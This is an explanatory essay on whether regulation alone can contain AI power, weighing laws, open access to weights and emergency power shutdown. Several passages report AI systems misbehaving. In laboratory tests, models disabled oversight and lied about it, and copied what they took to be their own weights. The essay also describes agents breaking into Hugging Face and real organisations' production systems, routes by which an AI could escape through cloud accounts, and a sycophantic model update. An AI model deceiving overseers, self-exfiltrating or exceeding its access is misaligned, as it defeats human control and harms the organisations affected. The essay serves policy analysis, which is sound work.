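# Can regulation alone contain AI power? Open access and emergency power shutdown as alternatives

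## What would it mean to contain AI power?

General-purpose AI systems are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and software or operating a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a small number of companies build them. Since a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments have publicly asked what harm these models could do and who could stop it.

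Containing AI power means keeping it within limits that people outside the developer can set and enforce. A company that restrains its own model but could drop the restraint next week has not contained it, because nobody outside the company can enforce the limit.

Arguments about AI often conflate two kinds of power: what AI systems can do by themselves, and what AI lets its owners do to others. The distinction matters in practice because some measures that guard against a runaway system also give its owners more power.

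### Runaway systems and powerful owners

The danger from AI systems themselves is usually called loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, requires only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately and that the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. Under this definition, loss of control can begin while recovery is still easy, which makes it more useful for planning a shutdown, since a shutdown is meant to happen before recovery becomes extremely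 difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively cede control, with no system working against them.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the active kind would require three things together: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. People largely choose the setting. An agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) might start new machines or copy its own weights if it has access to cloud computing, while a customer-service chatbot doesn't have that opportunity.

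Laboratory studies have produced parts of this. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied files to new servers after researchers had presented them as its own code and weights. Despite such results, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. That was before OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in July.

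Experts disagree about how much harm AI could do. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, and argues for continued monitoring of the component abilities as models become more autonomous. That seems a fair starting point. Even a weak case for a very large harm justifies some preparation. How much depends on what the preparation costs, and a plan to black out a data centre costs much more than a plan to revoke a password.

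AI can give its owners power even when it works as intended. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish autonomous misalignment, in which a system departs from what its makers intended, from harmful human use, which can start with a system that behaves correctly. A government that uses an obedient model to read every citizen's mail has not lost control of the model, and nor has a company that decides which of its rivals may buy its best one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can afford to own one.

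A remedy for either danger can make the other worse. Suppose one company holds the only copies of the most capable model. Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the model, would immediately end its monopoly on that model. But there would no longer be a single place from which to switch the model off. Somani and colleagues also warn that open models are harder to monitor, because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

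Under the opposite policy, the company guards its weights closely and some authority can shut the model down. Somani and colleagues recommend guarding the weights, which helps against a runaway system because a few copies are easier to find than thousands. But the company keeps its monopoly, and whoever controls the shutdown gains power over every hospital, firm and ministry that depends on the model. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects preparations for the most forceful measures to require national-security authorisation. That puts those measures in the hands of states, and people may have reason to fear how states themselves use AI.

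Somani and colleagues also propose mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers inside AI companies. These measures avoid the dilemma because either could expose a failing system or an abusive owner.

### Rules, wider access and withdrawal

Rules are the familiar way to contain AI power. A law can require a developer to test a model before release, report incidents, protect the weights and pay for harm. California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act both contain duties to assess and reduce loss-of-control threats. Companies also write rules for themselves. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026. In principle, rules can deal with both runaway AI systems and the owners of AI, but they work only if people obey them,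 inspect for compliance and prosecute violations.

Wider access is a way to limit the power of AI's owners. If many people, firms and countries can use capable AI, it becomes harder for a single holder to refuse service, charge what it likes, or use the technology against others who have nothing comparable. Access ranges from a chat page, to a paid connection that other companies' software can call, to open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. Some governments want wider access. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, calls responsible openness of models and fair access to compute and data essential in his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues.

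Withdrawal means taking away what a running system needs: its permissions, its network connection, its chips and, as a last resort, its electricity. The British computer scientist Alan Turing raised the idea in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He allowed that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position, for instance by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but said that even then the species ought to feel humbled. He did not put much weight on the idea, which takes up half a sentence, and in his other BBC talk that year he expected the machines to take control at some stage. Modern proposals are more elaborate. Gruetzemacher ranks them by severity, from closer monitoring and the isolation of a single system, through shutting down networks and denying compute, to shutting down power infrastructure, which he says would cause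 catastrophic collateral damage.

### Where an AI system physically exists

In 1951 a computer was one machine in one room, so there was little doubt about which power to turn off. An AI system today has several layers, which may belong to different companies and be in different countries.

The innermost layer is the file that holds a model's weights. Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The file does nothing by itself and stays on a disk without electricity, so a power cut can stop a model from running but does not delete it.

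A model can run only when its weights are in the memory of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). "Compute" usually means these chips and the time they run. A typical server, a computer about the size of a large suitcase, holds eight chips, and a data centre holds rows of servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, that share an owner or operator and contain specialised AI hardware.

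Many people who run models own none of this equipment. They rent servers through a cloud account, and whoever has the login and pays the bill can start machines, copy files onto them and stop them from anywhere in the world. Large developers rent too. Epoch AI's records list SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the data centre Colossus 1, and Anthropic, a competing developer, as its user. An order to stop a model there could go to the developer, the building's owner or the electricity supplier, which would be three separate organisations.

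Cloud accounts also matter for escape. To run outside its developer's machines, an AI system would have to get compute elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks involved. This obstacle depends on how strong the checks are, and a stolen account bypasses them.

The outermost layer is ordinary software, including the chat page, the filters for harmful requests, and the tools a model uses to search the web or run code. In Bengio and colleagues' terminology, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is the system built around several such models. An agent's weights may run in one data centre while the programs it has started run on computers elsewhere, and those programs may keep running after the model stops.

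### Training a model and running a copy

The main stage of training a frontier model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. Running the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task, which is called serving the model or inference, takes far less computing power.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, or one terabyte. A consumer hard disk can hold it, and a one-gigabit office connection can carry it in a little over two hours. Running it is harder, because the whole file has to fit in the chips' fast memory. One current server, NVIDIA's DGX B200, has eight GPUs with 1,440 gigabytes of memory between them and draws about 14.3 kilowatts at most. That leaves 440 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Two such servers would draw less than 29 kilowatts, about as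 much as four home chargers for electric cars.

Real models support this. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion weights at one byte each. According to *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide from the open-source software project vLLM, the smallest deployment for long texts needs 16 GPUs of an older type, or two servers. Operators do not need a link to Moonshot. Discoverer, a supercomputing centre in Bulgaria, explains how to run a later version in *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. Larger models do not need proportionally more hardware, because engineers have learned to store each weight in less space. AMD (2026), NVIDIA's competitor, ran the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 on eight of its own chips, from a file of about 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight.

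These are minimum figures for a single copy, and a commercial service needs more. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running the trillion-weight model on 128 GPUs, or 16 servers. Leading closed developers seldom publish the size of their models, so a trillion weights is a stand-in for a frontier model, which could be several times larger. But even at ten times the power, a copy would draw a few hundred kilowatts.

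Companies train models in data centres that need far more power than this. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest in November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. It had overtaken Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle's capacity is about 36,000 times the maximum draw of the two servers that can hold a trillion-weight model, and over 70,000 times that of one server.

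The comparison is rough, but the uncertainties are too small to close a gap of four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of 740 to 1,450 megawatts for New Carlisle. Actual power draw can also differ from capacity, and a site of this size may divide its chips among several training runs and a large serving workload.

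The gap matters for every proposal to contain AI by controlling the machines. A site that needs as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, and Epoch AI finds such sites using satellite images, building permits and visible cooling equipment. It tracks sites that would draw roughly 100 megawatts or more when fully built, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and warns that smaller sites are harder to find. One server with a copy of a trillion-weight model draws about a seven-thousandth of 100 megawatts.

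## Why might regulation alone be insufficient?

Almost everyone in the debate about AI power wants some rules, but people disagree about how much rules can achieve on their own. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that regulation is necessary but not enough. He made government action one of ten steps towards containment, alongside technical safety research, audits, control of the chip supply and alliances between countries. Carne Ross, a former British diplomat, goes further in *How Power Works* (2026), arguing that neither government regulation, nor self-regulation by companies, nor a mixture of the two will work.

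The case against relying on regulation alone rests on five arguments: that law is slow, that regulators know less than the companies they regulate, that AI development crosses borders, that companies break their promises, and that a regulator may serve the industry or abuse its own power. Some of these are arguments for better law rather than against relying on it.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has much stronger powers over general-purpose models than the American federal government does. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of these models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Act adds duties for the most capable models, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. For the first year, the European Commission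 could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026).

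The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before their public release. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of checks the companies agreed to: internal controls on their models, an internal team to ensure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

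In the United States, binding rules for frontier AI developers come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. In October, California added laws creating a process for validating AI auditors.

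Congress may override some of this. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. On 19 November one of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but they will share power with a president who dislikes AI regulation, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

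### Law is slower than the technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, firms and their customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The AI Act has faced both halves of the dilemma. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The duties for high-risk systems have since been delayed, and will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500, the official reasons are that the technical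 standards and the national authorities were late. The delay increases the number of exempt systems, because most high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will stay outside the rules unless their makers significantly change the design.

The postponement is good evidence that law is slow, but weaker evidence about frontier models than it looks, because the postponed duties mostly concern how employers, banks and manufacturers use AI. The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed.

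Acting quickly doesn't guarantee that a law will fit the problem either. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began during such testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that regulation works best when it responds to concrete examples of things going wrong, in a field where technology and social arrangements are stable. He doubts that rules for AI will work well, because they respond to broad fears in a field that changes quickly. He adds that people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, so preventing powerful AI from existing would also prevent people from learning how to control it.

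The EU's newest prohibition supports the first half of Hanson's rule and counts against the second. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban applied from 2 December. National authorities and the AI Office can fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The harm was concrete, and lawmakers acted even though image generation was changing quickly. The law requires adequate safeguards, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that adequate measures are those that reflect the state of the art, so the requirement tightens as the technology improves, without a new vote.

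Legislators can also start before they know what to require. In her talk *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield proposes a national registry of frontier models. At first, developers would only have to disclose certain facts to the registry in confidence. The agency would learn from those disclosures and could add required tests later, which would turn registration into a licence. The scheme addresses Collingridge's problem, whether or not Hadfield would put it that way, because it creates the structure early, while that is still easy, and leaves the detailed requirements until somebody knows what they should be.

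Another quick tool is liability, the duty to pay for harm. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, concedes that serious regulation may take more time than is available. As a stopgap, he proposes strict liability for systems that combine high capability, high autonomy and great generality. Companies would then pay for harm from these systems even if nobody could prove carelessness. Systems that lack one of the three traits would face ordinary liability. Developers already owe damages for harm, so a legislature could clarify the rule without first writing detailed safety standards. Aguirre doesn't think this is enough for the largest risks, and he is surely right, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

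Collingridge still thought control was possible, but he believed societies should worry less about forecasting and more about keeping the ability to change a technology after it has spread. For AI, that would mean keeping ways to withdraw a system even when nobody can yet say why it might be necessary.

### Regulators know less than developers

An AI regulator gets most of its information from the companies it regulates. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with principal–agent theory, which economists use when one party acts for another and knows things the other cannot easily observe. Frontier AI involves a chain of such relationships, in which society relies on governments, governments on laboratories, and boards on executives. At each link, the people who know more may also have stronger reasons to go ahead than to stop.

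In the summer of 2026, even the developers knew too little about what their models had done. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their test agents in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of real organisations. An outside regulator would have known even less, because the companies held the records.

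*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) examines how much outsiders could detect without the companies' help, using public traces such as shared transcripts and records of internet infrastructure. Based on a literature review and interviews with 14 experts, it concludes that such monitoring is partly feasible and worth building now. But the monitoring cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most informative records are proprietary.

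Limited staffing widens the gap. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The law can reduce much of this ignorance. In 2023, Hadfield found it stunning that governments could not see what AI companies were building. Her proposed registry would collect each model's training data, methods, size, known capabilities, test results and safeguards. The EU now has powers to demand information and evaluate models, which partly serve the same purpose.

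Regulators in other industries have managed despite knowing less than the firms they oversee. An aircraft maker knows more about its aircraft than any inspector, but it cannot sell an airliner until an aviation authority certifies it. When an airliner crashes, independent investigators look for the cause and publish what they find so the whole industry can learn from it. Commercial flying has become very safe under these rules. But oversight can also weaken over time. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the regulator let Boeing check its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

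Rosenbacke and colleagues think bank supervision is a better model for AI than auditing, for three reasons. The bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and it can ultimately take action, such as freezing a product. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but that access provides none of these three safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

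Regulation can fail even when the regulator knows about the problem. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had broad powers and had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The aviation comparison fails in one respect, because Boeing's engineers can explain why a wing holds, but AI developers often cannot explain why a model does what it does. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and wants compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that explaining models is getting harder as they become more powerful. A law can make a company share what it knows, or wait until somebody understands the model, but it cannot produce that understanding.

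### AI development crosses borders

A country can restrain only its own AI companies. In September 2026, the leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that a company that pauses while its rivals continue does not make the world safer and may lose years of work and its place at the frontier.

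Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, describes the situation with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Dasdan gives five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

- several players decide independently;
- each can hold back or press on, and pressing on harms the others;
- each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do;
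- all would be better off if all held back;
- nobody can readily enforce an agreement to hold back.

Suppose two companies can each race or pause. A company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing if its rival pauses, and 1 by racing and 0 by pausing if its rival races. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, though both could have had 3 by pausing.

A government can escape this trap inside its own borders by fining companies that race. A 2-point fine cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, which makes pausing the better choice against a rival that pauses. Pausing is also better against a rival that races, because it still yields 0 while racing now yields −1. But a company abroad doesn't pay the fine, so it keeps racing, and the domestic company loses whether it pauses or races.

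Dasdan argues that AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were, partly because civilian and military uses are hard to separate and compliance is hard to verify. His ranking comes from an index he constructed himself, so it shouldn't carry much weight. The main disagreement is over the third condition. A government would not do better by racing if it believed that winning would destroy it too. People who expect a race to continue anyway assume that leaders either don't believe this or think winning is worth the risk.

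Ross accepts that arms control once constrained nuclear weapons, but says it worked because only governments had them. He compares AI to biological weapons, which are fairly easy to make and hide despite a treaty banning them. Still, rivals can agree to inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987 when they agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Whether AI could have a similar agreement depends mostly on whether there is something to inspect.

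Chips are the best candidate for control. Aguirre argues that software is easy to copy and send abroad, whereas large amounts of computing power are, like enriched uranium, scarce, expensive and hard to produce. A few companies supply the relevant chips, so he says governments would need the cooperation of only a handful of firms to check compliance with a legal limit on training. Chips could also have security features that report their location, block connections to unapproved chips, or stop them working unless someone regularly renews their permission. Aguirre would start by limiting the total computation behind a model's output to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Suleyman also wants to use choke points in the supply chain, though mainly to gain time.

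American export controls offer mixed evidence of how this works in practice. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model concerned. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that Commerce addressed only on 16 November. These figures come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

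The export record doesn't support Ross's claim that regulating chips is all but impossible even with one dominant supplier. Officials knew how many chips they had approved and for whom, whereas nobody knows how many copies of a published model exist or who has them. But officials didn't consistently want to refuse approval. Smuggling is a separate weakness. In November, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

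A more basic limit of chip controls is that they mostly restrict training, and do much less to restrict running a finished model on a server or two. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. After three years at those rates, the same answers would cost between a 27th and a 27,000th of the original price. That range is far too wide for planning, and it describes the cost of using models, not training them. But even at the slowest rate, more and more people could afford a given capability, and a regulator who wanted to control it would have to watch more and more of them. Aguirre admits that his limits would also apply to ever smaller clusters as hardware improves.

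Hadfield suggests that a country can influence foreign companies without having authority over them, by controlling who sells to its citizens. Her proposal would make it illegal to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model. Companies invest billions because they expect customers, so losing a large market would weaken their incentive to build such a model at all.

The EU's power to restrict market access probably matters more than its fines. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A company that makes commitments on that scale might treat a fine of €1.5 billion as a business expense, but it could not treat the loss of its European customers that way. However, restricting market access would not constrain a foreign military that builds AI for itself, or someone who downloads a model for free and tells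 nobody. Governments would need treaties to constrain other states.

### Companies weaken their promises

Companies can make voluntary commitments quickly and apply them to all their work, wherever it happens, but they can also drop them quickly. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

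The change fits the incentives of the AI race. A promise to stop is easy to make while a company doesn't expect to need it, but becomes hard to keep when it would matter. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely think that pausing while competitors continue would make the world less safe, but that would not help anyone who had relied on the pledge.

The White House accord has had the same weakness from the start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord's text says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

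The AI accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept its word, but a company that misses one faces no penalty under the accord.

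Self-regulation has sometimes developed into firmer oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of New York's clearing house, where banks settled payments with each other. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Statutory regulation later took over this role. But expulsion from a clearing house hurts a bank, and the signatories of the accord have agreed on no comparable penalty.

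A company's public promises can also have legal effects that it did not intend. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, can act against deceptive business practices, which might include advertising a safety promise and then breaking it. The FTC has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices.

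Broken promises mostly show that self-regulation is insufficient, which is an argument for law. They would be an argument against law only if legislators gave way to pressure in the same manner, which they sometimes do. Colorado, for example, passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that Musk's AI company and the Justice Department had brought against it. The privacy group EPIC says the replacement lacks many important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

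In Utah, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which failed in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the legislation.

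Other legislatures have resisted pressure to weaken AI regulation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the industry had asked him to veto it. Lawmakers can weaken a statute, but they have to vote on it in public, whereas Anthropic changed its policy by publishing a new version.

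### The regulator may be the problem

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The industry may want weak rules, or it may want strict ones that only large companies can afford to follow. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for strict rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". Such rules would disadvantage small laboratories and open-source projects.

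Secrecy in Washington makes the suspicion hard to dismiss. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House discussed its approach to frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies but kept its framework private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked for the framework to be published, arguing that a government that reviews AI models needs public oversight itself. The accord also provides for its six signatories to meet regularly and set standards, so the companies will write some of the standards they must meet.

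The government has also had close relations with Nvidia. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, resigned on 12 November during a counter-intelligence scandal. He returned eleven days later, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to reinstate him. The same administration decides which Nvidia chips may go to China. Lau and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman says the department followed proper procedure. These events don't prove regulatory capture, but a trusted regulator would keep more distance from the company.

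Other critics fear a regulator that is too powerful. Hanson observes that agencies tend to expand their scope even when technology and public opinion don't change. He sees no natural line between AI and other software, so an AI regulator might end up overseeing most software and hardware. Since the number of people who can afford powerful AI is growing, he thinks effective control would eventually require something like a world government. Ross also worries that centralised control could spread harm, and notes that governments already use AI to improve their surveillance of citizens. A state that reviews every frontier model before release would learn about new capabilities before its citizens do.

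To avoid capture by industry, a regulator needs independence and probably more power over the companies it regulates, but keeping it from abusing its power means giving it less or having more people watch how it uses it. A good design has to address both risks, and some of the proposals partly do.

Thresholds reduce the advantage that regulation gives large companies by sparing small laboratories some or all of the requirements. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the Utah bill reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. But a fixed threshold for operations would gradually cover small laboratories too as computing gets cheaper. A revenue threshold avoids that problem but would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

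Independent funding would also help. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest paying supervisors from a fund that all the laboratories contribute to and an independent body manages, so that no laboratory could punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the budget.

Hadfield would spread enforcement more widely. She compares AI with employment law, which makes employers check each worker's right to work, and with banking, where banks must check their customers. Companies' own lawyers want to avoid penalties, so the government doesn't need an inspector in every office. If buyers of AI services had to check that a model was registered, thousands of compliance departments would do most of the policing. This would make enforcement harder to capture or overwhelm. But one agency would still decide which models to strike from the register, and Hadfield says explicitly that this power would work as an off switch.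 People who fear the state would want the reasons for such decisions published and courts able to review them.

### Insufficient or useless?

Ross's conclusion that regulation will not work at all goes further than the five arguments support. It also relies on the premise that AI resembles a complex system, in which a very large number of independent agents interact constantly and small changes can have large and unpredictable effects. He says no top-down authority can control such a system.

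The premise may well be true, but the conclusion is too strong. National economies also have millions of independent agents and unpredictable crises. Central banks cannot control them precisely, but they still influence inflation by changing interest rates. Ross responds to the comparison with finance by saying, correctly, that financial regulators failed to prevent the crash of 2008. That was a serious failure, but it is not evidence that the banks would have behaved better without supervision. His alternative is a society of self-governing groups that would resist harm from AI as an immunised population resists disease. He calls this only a hypothesis, and such a society would take far longer to build than a registry.

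Wider access and emergency shutdown still depend on law. Legislators decide whether and on what conditions a company may publish its weights. Under Hadfield's scheme, even giving away an unregistered model would be a crime or a civil offence. Someone must have the legal authority to order a shutdown, and a developer under commercial pressure is more likely to keep a working stop mechanism if the law requires it. So the realistic choice is between rules that rely on companies' compliance alone and rules also backed by some technical means.

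If every company in a country obeyed good rules perfectly, inspectors would find more faults before release, and the public would hear about incidents that companies now keep to themselves. Those gains would be worth having on their own, but someone abroad could still run a copy of a capable model. A system could still behave in a way that neither its developer nor the inspectors had foreseen, and somebody would then have to stop it. And if the government itself owned the most powerful AI, it could rewrite the rules whenever they got in its way.

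## What does making AI accessible involve, and can it be undone?

Wider access, the first alternative to relying on rules alone, can mean anything from a chat page to a copy of the model on a user's own computer. In general, the more users can do with a model, the less access the provider can later withdraw, and once a developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the model at all.

### From a chat page to a public supercomputer

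A hosted chat service gives users the least control over the model. The model runs on the provider's machines, and filters may check questions and answers. Users need no hardware or expertise to run it. The provider can close an account, block a subject or replace the model overnight. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and that outsiders then found it flattering users excessively and encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version.

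A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the model, so a firm can build products on it. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, while the weights stay with the provider. The provider can still check who its customers are, watch for misuse, cut people off, and retire a model even if somebody's business depends on it.

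Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, sees an enormous difference between having a model and using it through a service. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that people with the full model can study and change its weights directly, so they can build the next model faster than people who can only use it through a restricted service.

Under staged access, a developer gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public can't use. Security teams can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The developer can end access at any time, but it can't take back what users have learned. According to Casper and colleagues, developers can also use a limited release to watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before they publish anything.

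Some technical designs would make it easier to give only trusted users access to hazardous knowledge. A developer can train a model so that this knowledge sits in a small part of the weights, then remove that part from the public version. A developer can also train a model without the hazardous material and let it look the material up in a database that only trusted users can reach.

Downloadable weights let people run the model themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists several benefits of this. An organisation can keep sensitive data on its own premises, work without an internet connection, adapt the model to a language that commercial providers neglect, or check the developer's claims about it. The developer can stop offering the download and issuing updates. If the licence restricts use, the developer can also sue a company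 that it discovers breaking the terms.

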